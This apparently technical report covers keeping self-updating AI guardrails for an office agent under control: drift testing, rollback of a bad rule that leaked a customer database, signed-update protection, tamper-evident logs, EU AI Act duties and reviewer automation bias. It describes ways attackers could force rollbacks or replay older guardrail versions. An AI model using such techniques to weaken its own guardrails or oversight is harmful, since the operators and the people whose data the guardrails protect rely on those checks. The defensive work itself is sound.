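Sangfor's scores show the pattern on a small scale. After the classifier learned to detect attacks in classical Chinese, its score on those attacks fell from 96.7 to 96.1, 95.6 and then 95.2 over the next three updates. Each drop was far below the 5-point limit. The extra training after the role-play update then brought the score back up to 96.4.

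Small steps are also very hard to detect. The number of cases needed to compare two error rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

for each version. The value 1.96 gives a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size.

| Change to detect | Cases needed per version |
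|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals rise from 2% to 4% | 1,140 harmless |
| Wrongful refusals rise from 2% to 3% | 3,820 harmless |
| Wrongful refusals rise from 2% to 2.5% | 13,800 harmless |
| Missed attacks rise from 5% to 10% | 430 harmful |

With 1,140 harmless cases, the company would detect a single half-percentage-point rise in wrongful refusals only about one time in eight. Four such rises would double the rate from 2% to 4%, and a comparison with January's version would probably show the change. Many published tests are much smaller. Slater used 260 harmless prompts, which would give about a 27% chance of detecting the same doubling.

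The formula assumes each version decides a different set of cases. Running both versions on the same cases requires fewer of them, because only the cases they decide differently matter. Suppose the new version refuses 2.5% of harmless cases that the old one allowed, and allows 0.5% that the old one refused. About 590 cases would then be enough to detect the rise from 2% to 4%.

Testing many versions also produces false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of one, twenty independent tests have a 64% chance of at least one (1 − 0.95^20). Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with VEPA's evidence gate, which rechecks each rule after every round but has no guarantee covering all the rounds together. The company could confirm each alarm on a second set of cases before acting on it. It could also lower the false alarm rate to 0.25% per test, but it would then need about 2,170 harmless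 cases instead of 1,140.

An overall rate can hide a serious change in how the guardrail treats one kind of request. If only 20 of the 1,140 harmless cases are emails to auditors, the guardrail could start refusing all of them and the overall refusal rate would rise by less than two points. The company should choose the few kinds of request that matter most and collect enough cases of each to test them separately.

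### When the reference set goes out of date

A fixed reference set lets you compare versions, but it gradually becomes less like real traffic. It lacks new attacks, and some of its labels become wrong as contracts end and policies change. Sangfor's original classifier scored 94 on one general benchmark but 22 on false claims about territory, a subject its training hadn't covered.

Developers can also overfit to the set, improving the score without improving the guardrail. Suppose an update process tests 30 candidate versions on 500 cases, and each candidate's true accuracy is 90%. If their errors are independent, the best one will score about 92.7% by luck. Repeating this for every update would make the score increasingly misleading.

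One remedy is to keep some cases hidden from the people and programs that write updates. Uber separates the cases that prompt a change from those that test it. Pal and colleagues also keep near-copies, and variants from the same attack campaign, in the same group, because otherwise a rule could pass by recognising a reworded version of a case it came from. Hidden cases lose their value if the team keeps adjusting the rules after seeing detailed results, so the testers should report only whether a version passed and should regularly replace some of the cases.

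Fresh samples of real traffic show how the guardrail handles current requests, but they need labels. Uber uses a stronger language model as a first judge. The judge sees the message and the agent's permitted functions but not the guardrail's decision, which could influence it. Independent reviewers then check the cases where the judge and the guardrail disagree, and a sample of those where they agree.

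Checking agreements matters because both models can make the same mistake. Suppose they disagree on 200 of 10,000 messages, and reviewers find that the guardrail was wrong in 60 of these. The reviewers also check 500 of the 9,800 agreements and find five mistakes, or 1%, which suggests about 98 mistakes among all the agreements. A team that checked only disagreements would miss more than half of the mistakes.

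Random human review also has limits, especially for catching rare breaches. If reviewers check 300 allowed actions and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1% of allowed actions are harmful. A service that allows 100,000 actions an hour could still be allowing nearly 1,000 harmful ones in that time. The operator also needs a collection of known attacks, because random samples will contain too few.

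### Running an old version in parallel

The operator can also run an old version of the guardrail on a copy of the live traffic, without letting it allow or refuse anything. Uber similarly runs new policies beside the active one before they take effect. Running a frozen old version instead shows how much all the updates together have changed the guardrail's decisions.

Suppose the January and October versions of the office agent's guardrail disagree on 600 of 100,000 requests. October's version allows 520 that January's would have refused and refuses 80 that January's would have allowed. These counts show that the guardrail has become more permissive overall, without anyone having to label cases. Reviewers could then check 100 of the newly allowed requests. If 15 are mistakes, the updates have probably led to about 78 wrongful permissions in this traffic. Grouping the newly allowed requests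 by recipient might show that most come from exceptions for advisers.

The comparison can't reveal mistakes that both versions make. If both rely on the same supplier's model, a change to that model may also affect them in the same way, so the operator still has to rerun the saved January cases. Running the old version on every request could double the cost of checking, but running it on a random 1% of traffic would often be enough. The copied requests need the same protection as the originals because they contain the same confidential files.

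January's version will eventually become a poor baseline, because most of the differences between its decisions and the current system's will come from changes the operator wanted. The operator can then choose a newer baseline, but it should first run the two baselines side by side and record how they differ. Otherwise, any drift up to that point becomes part of the new baseline.

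## Rolling back a bad update and keeping an auditable record

Suppose the office agent's guardrail has gone through three versions. Version 1 contained rule A, which blocks sending confidential files to outsiders. Version 2 added rule B, which lets the audit firm receive files for the annual audit and takes priority over A. Version 3 added repair C, which blocks sharing confidential files through public links. It was added after an employee noticed that the agent could share a salary spreadsheet this way. Rule A had never applied to public links because a link has no recipient.

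A week later, someone discovers that rule B has let the agent send the customer database to the audit firm. Returning to version 1, the last version before B, would block further transfers of the database, but it would also remove rule C, so the agent could publish salary spreadsheets again.

### Three ways to undo an update

The company could restore version 1 in full, remove only rule B, or release a corrected B that covers accounting records and nothing else.

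| Action | Version 3 | Full rollback to version 1 | Remove only B | Correct B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send the ledger to the audit firm for the audit | allow | refuse | refuse | allow |
| Send the customer database to the audit firm for the audit | allow | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| Share a salary spreadsheet by public link | refuse | allow | refuse | refuse |

Full rollback is best when nobody knows which change caused the problem, or when the checker keeps crashing. Cloudflare resolved most of its November 2025 outage by restoring an earlier file. Full rollback is also the only quick option for a retrained classifier, because engineers can't remove a single learned change from its weights. But the longer a fault goes unnoticed, the more later updates a full rollback removes. If a loop adds ten rules a day and a bad rule goes unnoticed for twelve days, a full rollback also removes about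 120 later rules.

Removing one rule works when engineers know which rule is at fault and no other rule depends on it. In Slater's framework, another rule may still block the same request after an operator switches off the one named in a complaint. Removing a rule can also leave a gap. If a company had split rule A to make room for rule B, it would have to restore the original A when it removed B.

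Only a corrected rule lets the finance department send the ledger, but someone has to write it, check it and release it in stages. The company could sensibly remove B at once and release the corrected rule a day or two later. If it had to restore version 1 because the cause was unclear, it could then test C by itself and put it back first.

### What a rollback has to restore

Restoring the text of the rules doesn't always restore the decisions. VEPA lets a rule affect decisions only while the median estimate of its error rate is 5% or less. Suppose the office agent used VEPA, and rule A had 200 supporting cases. While B was in force, employees confirmed that 12 ledger emails were correct. Each email sent a confidential file to an outsider, so each counts against A.

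If the company restores A's text but keeps the current counts, A's estimated error rate is about 6%. VEPA would leave A inactive, and a fallback would determine whether the agent may email the customer database to a private address. Nguyen and colleagues don't report such a case, but it follows from their published settings. To get version 1's behaviour back, the company must also restore version 1's evidence counts. It should keep the newer evidence separately, because engineers will want it when they correct B.

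Several other parts can cause similar trouble.

| What to save with each version | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Thresholds for similarity and confidence | A restored rule covers more or fewer requests than before |
| Evidence counts and each rule's active status | A good rule stays inactive, or a doubtful one takes effect |
| Written memory, and the settings that select from it | The judging model reads different guidance |
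| Classifier weights and cut-off score | The same message gets a different decision |
| The model that turns prompts into numbers | Similarity rules compare numbers that no longer have the same meaning |
| The parser, which turns a message into fields, and its list of allowed values | Old rules test for values that the parser no longer produces |
| The judging model's version and instructions | The same rules lead to different decisions |

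The company may not control all of these. If a supplier has withdrawn the judging model that version 1 used, nobody can restore version 1 exactly. The nearest substitute is to run the old rules with the current model on the reference set and compare the results with version 1's saved decisions. The saved copy also has to survive a restart. Slater describes the framework's rule store as in-memory, so an operator who doesn't save it to disk could lose every learned rule when the program stops.

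Engineers should practise restoring an old version on a test machine. Otherwise they may discover during an incident that part of that version is missing.

### Stopping the loop from relearning the mistake

After a rollback, the feedback that produced the bad rule is still stored. If the update loop keeps running, it may propose the same rule again within hours.

Neither Slater's framework nor VEPA has an obvious defence against this. After an operator switches off one of Slater's rules, the framework writes a new one when a similar attack next reaches the output checker. The published procedure doesn't compare the new rule with rules an operator has rejected. VEPA tests each proposed rule against all its stored feedback. If B had 20 supporting cases and none against, it would qualify again immediately, because it needs only 13. Adding the customer database as a confirmed counterexample would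 raise the requirement to about 32, which B would meet after twelve more ledger emails.

The operator should therefore pause learning before rolling back, and resume only after correcting or setting aside the feedback that led to the bad rule. The operator can also add "customer database to the audit firm: refuse" to the fixed list of cases that every version must get right, so that any rule that releases the database will fail. This is more reliable than banning B's exact wording, because the model could write the same rule in other words.

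Pausing all updates leaves the guardrail unable to respond to new attacks. As a compromise, the loop can keep adding tested blocking rules but draft permissions without putting them into effect. The finance department will also keep making justified complaints about the ledger during the pause, so the pause should end with a corrected rule.

### Dealing with what already happened

A rollback changes only future decisions. It can't recall the customer database, just as withdrawing CrowdStrike's file didn't restart the computers that had already crashed.

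If the log records which rule was behind each decision, the company can at least find out how much damage rule B did. An engineer can take a few minutes to list every file that B released, and the company can ask the audit firm to delete the ones it shouldn't have received. Without that record, somebody would have to read every email sent to the firm. Speed matters because, under EU data protection law, a company generally has 72 hours after learning of a serious personal data breach to notify the regulator.

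Some actions that the bad version approved may not have run yet. If version 3 approved an email the agent has scheduled for tonight, the restored guardrail should check it again before the agent sends it. After rolling back a bad blocking rule, the company should tell the people whose requests the rule blocked, since many will have given up or found another route.

### Preventing an attacker from restoring an old version

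An attacker who wants a salary spreadsheet would like the guardrail to run version 2, which lacks repair C. Checking the company's digital signature on the file doesn't stop the guardrail from running version 2, because the company signed that version.

The Update Framework is a specification for protecting software updates against this and related attacks. Work on it began in 2009, after two researchers had found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers, the programs that install and update software. It divides the signing between four roles:

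- Root states which keys the machines should trust for the other roles.
- Targets lists the files a machine may install, with the size and hash of each. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, which changes if the contents change.
- Snapshot lists the current version number of every targets list, so an attacker can't combine parts from different dates.
- Timestamp identifies the latest snapshot. An automatic process signs it again at short intervals, and each copy soon expires.

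Each machine records the version numbers it has accepted and rejects anything lower. If it has accepted version 3, it will reject version 2, even if version 2 is correctly signed. The same check would block the company's rollback if engineers sent out the old file under its old number, so they have to release the old contents as version 4. For the office agent, version 4 could contain A and C without B.

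An attacker could instead try to keep machines on version 3 after the company has withdrawn B. The Update Framework's *Security* describes this as an indefinite freeze attack, in which the attacker keeps presenting files that the machine has already seen. If timestamps expire after an hour, a machine that can't get a fresh one will detect the problem within an hour. The framework leaves the response to the operator. The office agent could raise an alert and hold emails to outsiders, but it would also hold them whenever the company's signing service broke down.

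A third trick is to steal the snapshot and timestamp keys and publish an enormous version number, so that every genuine update looks old. To recover, the root role replaces the stolen keys, and each machine deletes its stored snapshot and timestamp data and restarts its version count.

These protections can fail through a simple programming error. AVID (2026), a database of AI vulnerabilities, includes a 2022 flaw in go-tuf, a program that implements the framework. For every role except root, go-tuf compared the new version number with zero instead of the last number it had accepted, so the check always passed. An operator should regularly send a test machine an old signed version and check that the machine rejects it.

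The framework forbids using keys that an automated process can reach for any role that decides what machines install, but a self-updating guardrail needs such a key if its loop releases rules within minutes with nobody present. However, the framework lets the targets role delegate trust for only some files. The company could give the loop a key for a file of blocking rules and have a person keep the key for permissions offline. Since the delegation covers file names and not contents, the checker must also reject any permission in the blocking file. Someone who stole the loop's key could then block legitimate work, but couldn't release the customer database by adding a rule.

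### Automatic rollback

A program can start a rollback much faster than a person, but it needs a reliable signal. Crashes are good signals, and so is a wrong decision on any case from the fixed list that every version must get right. A rise in refusals is less reliable, because the guardrail also refuses more requests when it is successfully stopping an attack, and rolling back then would remove the rule that was working.

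An attacker could send hundreds of obvious attacks to raise the refusal rate and trigger a rollback, then use the weakness that the old version still has. Comparing the new version with the old one on the same traffic largely prevents this. If both refuse the extra messages, the update didn't cause the rise in refusals.

Frequent checks also produce false alarms. A check every five minutes runs 288 times a day, so a 1% false-alarm rate means almost three unnecessary rollbacks a day. Requiring three bad results in a row would nearly eliminate unnecessary rollbacks if the checks were independent, and would delay a necessary rollback by only ten minutes. With real traffic, the checks are not fully independent, because a busy hour can affect several in a row.

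The system can also switch back and forth between two versions of its rules. Suppose a new rule stops an attack but pushes refusals above the limit. The system rolls the rule back and refusals fall, so it releases the rule again, refusals rise, and the cycle repeats. An attacker who keeps trying will get through whenever the rule is off, and employees will see an email refused an hour after the same one was accepted.

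Engineers usually prevent such cycles by making it harder to return to a state than to leave it. The guardrail could roll back automatically once, then block the rejected update until a person has examined it. Rolling back often loosens the guardrail by removing blocking rules, so the program should choose only from earlier versions that still refuse everything on the current list of required refusals. Version 1 would fail this check once the company had added the public link to that list. If no earlier version passes, the agent should stop taking risky actions and wait for a person.

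### What to record

To explain a decision, an auditor needs a history of each rule as well as a log of what the guardrail did. The entry for rule B might look like this.

| Field | Entry for rule B |
|---|---|
| Origin | Complaint 118, about a refused ledger |
| Evidence | 14 ledger emails for, listed by case number; none against |
| Author | Name and version of the model, with its instructions and full output |
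| Related rules | Conflicts with A; B takes priority |
| Checks | Results of the reference set, loading test and staged release |
| Approver | Head of finance, 3 March, with the examples she saw |
| Activation | Version 2, 4 March, 09:00 |
| Removal | Version 4, 18 March, 15:20, because B released the customer database |

The list of evidence already shows that things went wrong because nobody had tested B on another kind of file. All 14 cases in it concern the ledger.

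VEPA produces part of such a record. Nguyen and colleagues instruct the rule-writing model to identify the rules it is changing and briefly explain each edit, and the system keeps inactive rules for auditing. The explanations are useful, but they are only the model's own account. The operator also has to save the rule itself, because the model runs with a setting that makes its output vary, and repeating the same request later could produce a different rule.

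For each decision, the log should record the time, a description of the event, the version of the rule set, every rule that matched and the result. It should also record whether a rule or a fallback model made the decision. If three rules matched but the log names only one, an engineer may remove that rule and get the same result because the other two still match.

### Replaying a disputed decision

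Suppose an auditor asks why the agent sent the customer database on 14 March. With typed rules, she can look up the decision, load the version of the rules that was in force and run the saved event through it. Rule B applies and the result is "allow", as it was in March. She then runs the same event without B and the result is "refuse", so B caused the agent to allow it.

This replay is exact only if the log contains the typed event, because VEPA's parser could describe the same email differently a second time. The auditor also has to compare the logged description with the email, since the rules may have worked correctly on a false description.

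Decisions based on prose rules are much harder to replay, because a model has to interpret the rules. LiSA gives its judging model at most four stored rules for each request, so an auditor needs to know which rules were retrieved, how they were worded at the time, and which model applied them. Even with that record, the model may give a different answer on another run, or its supplier may have replaced it.

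She can repeat the decision many times and count the results. If the model allows the email in all 20 runs, she can be 95% confident that it would refuse fewer than about 14% of the time. These results show that the decision wasn't a fluke, but not what caused it. She can learn more about the cause by removing one rule at a time and repeating the 20 runs for each.

VEPA's fallback model must mark each rule it receives as applied, skipped, overridden or uncertain before deciding. An auditor can then check, for example, whether the model ignored a particular rule. But a model's explanation may not match what led to its answer, so the auditor should treat it as a lead and test it by changing the rules.

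### Protecting the log

If the update loop can edit the log, a fault or an attacker could change a rule and erase the evidence. The loop should therefore be allowed to add entries but not to alter or delete them. The checker that makes each decision should log it under a separate account that the loop can't use.

Chaining the entries makes later changes visible. Each entry includes a hash of the one before it:

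*h*ₙ = hash(*h*ₙ₋₁, entry *n*)

If someone changes entry 50, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 51. An attacker who controls the whole log could recalculate every later hash or delete the most recent entries. If the company sends the latest hash to an outside party every hour, the attacker could rewrite at most the last hour of entries without leaving a trace. A hash chain can't show that an entry was true or that the checker recorded everything, so auditors should also compare the log with another source, such as the mail server's list of sent messages.

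#### Keeping records and protecting privacy

An auditor would like the company to keep every original email for years. But the log would then become a second store of the company's most confidential files, and data protection law requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need.

The company could keep the typed event for two years and the original email for 90 days. Once the email was deleted, an auditor could still check whether the rules followed from the description, but not whether the description was right. For disputed cases, the company would need to preserve the email before the 90 days ran out.

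The company also has to be able to delete an email without breaking the hash chain. If it encrypts each email with a separate key, it can destroy that key to make the email unreadable without changing the entry or its hash. Storing only a plain hash of the content can still reveal private information, since someone could hash a list of likely names and see which one matches.

### The EU's logging duties

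Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, this requirement applies from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems, such as recruitment agents, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the later dates give the EU's standards body time to publish compliance standards.

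The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system after its release. A guardrail that rewrites itself therefore seems to need a log of rule changes as well as decisions, because a log of only "allow" and "refuse" wouldn't reveal a modification. But the Act doesn't explicitly require a log of rule changes, and aai-institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. Article 12 lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Those logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

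Bernstein's *EU AI Act Article 12 evidence pack*, a guide for a logging tool, gives the minimum period for keeping logs as six months, or ten years for high-risk systems. The ten-year figure appears to be a mistake, because the Act's ten-year period covers technical documentation, and the general minimum for the logs of high-risk systems is six months. A rule's history could reasonably count as both a log and technical documentation, so a provider would be safer keeping it for ten years, with personal details removed.

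Providers of high-risk systems must also have a plan for monitoring them after release. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* reports that the European Commission must publish guidance and a template for these plans by 2 September 2027, only three months before the first logging duties begin.

Another obligation starts sooner, on 2 December 2026, and isn't limited to high-risk systems. The Act will prohibit AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that providers need reasonable safeguards for systems that could foreseeably produce such material without being designed to, and lists runtime guardrails as one example. If someone reports a way around the safeguards, the provider should take adequate corrective measures. The explanation doesn't require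 an audit log, but a provider without one would find it hard to show when it received a report and what it changed.

### The limits of human approval

An approver's name in the record shows that someone approved the rule, but not that they understood it. At five minutes a rule, reviewing the 240 rules from a typical trial of Slater's framework would take 20 hours, and few people could stay attentive throughout.

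People also rely too much on automated suggestions, even in work they know well. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced group gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were 82% and about 45%. A reviewer who sees a well-written rule proposal and a row of passed checks faces a similar temptation to accept the proposal, though reviewing a rule isn't the same as reading a scan. The AI Act's Article 14 requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to remain aware of this "automation bias".

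Approval figures are weak evidence of how well reviewers catch bad rules. If 5 out of 240 rules are bad, a reviewer who approves all 240 without reading them will be right about 98% of the time.

The company can measure a reviewer's attention by adding deliberately bad rules to the queue, blocked from taking effect. If she catches six out of ten, she probably misses many real ones too, although with only ten tests her true catch rate could be from about 26% to 88%. The company would have to repeat the exercise over several months to get a useful figure.

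It also helps if the head of finance decides whether the audit firm should receive the ledger, the payroll and the customer database before she sees what rule B would do with them. If her decisions differ from the rule's results, she has found a fault that she might have missed when reading the rule. This takes longer for each rule, so the company should reserve it for permissions and for rules that affect many people, and rely on automatic tests for narrow blocking rules. If the loop still proposes more permissions than she can properly examine, the extra ones should wait and the existing refusals should stay in force.
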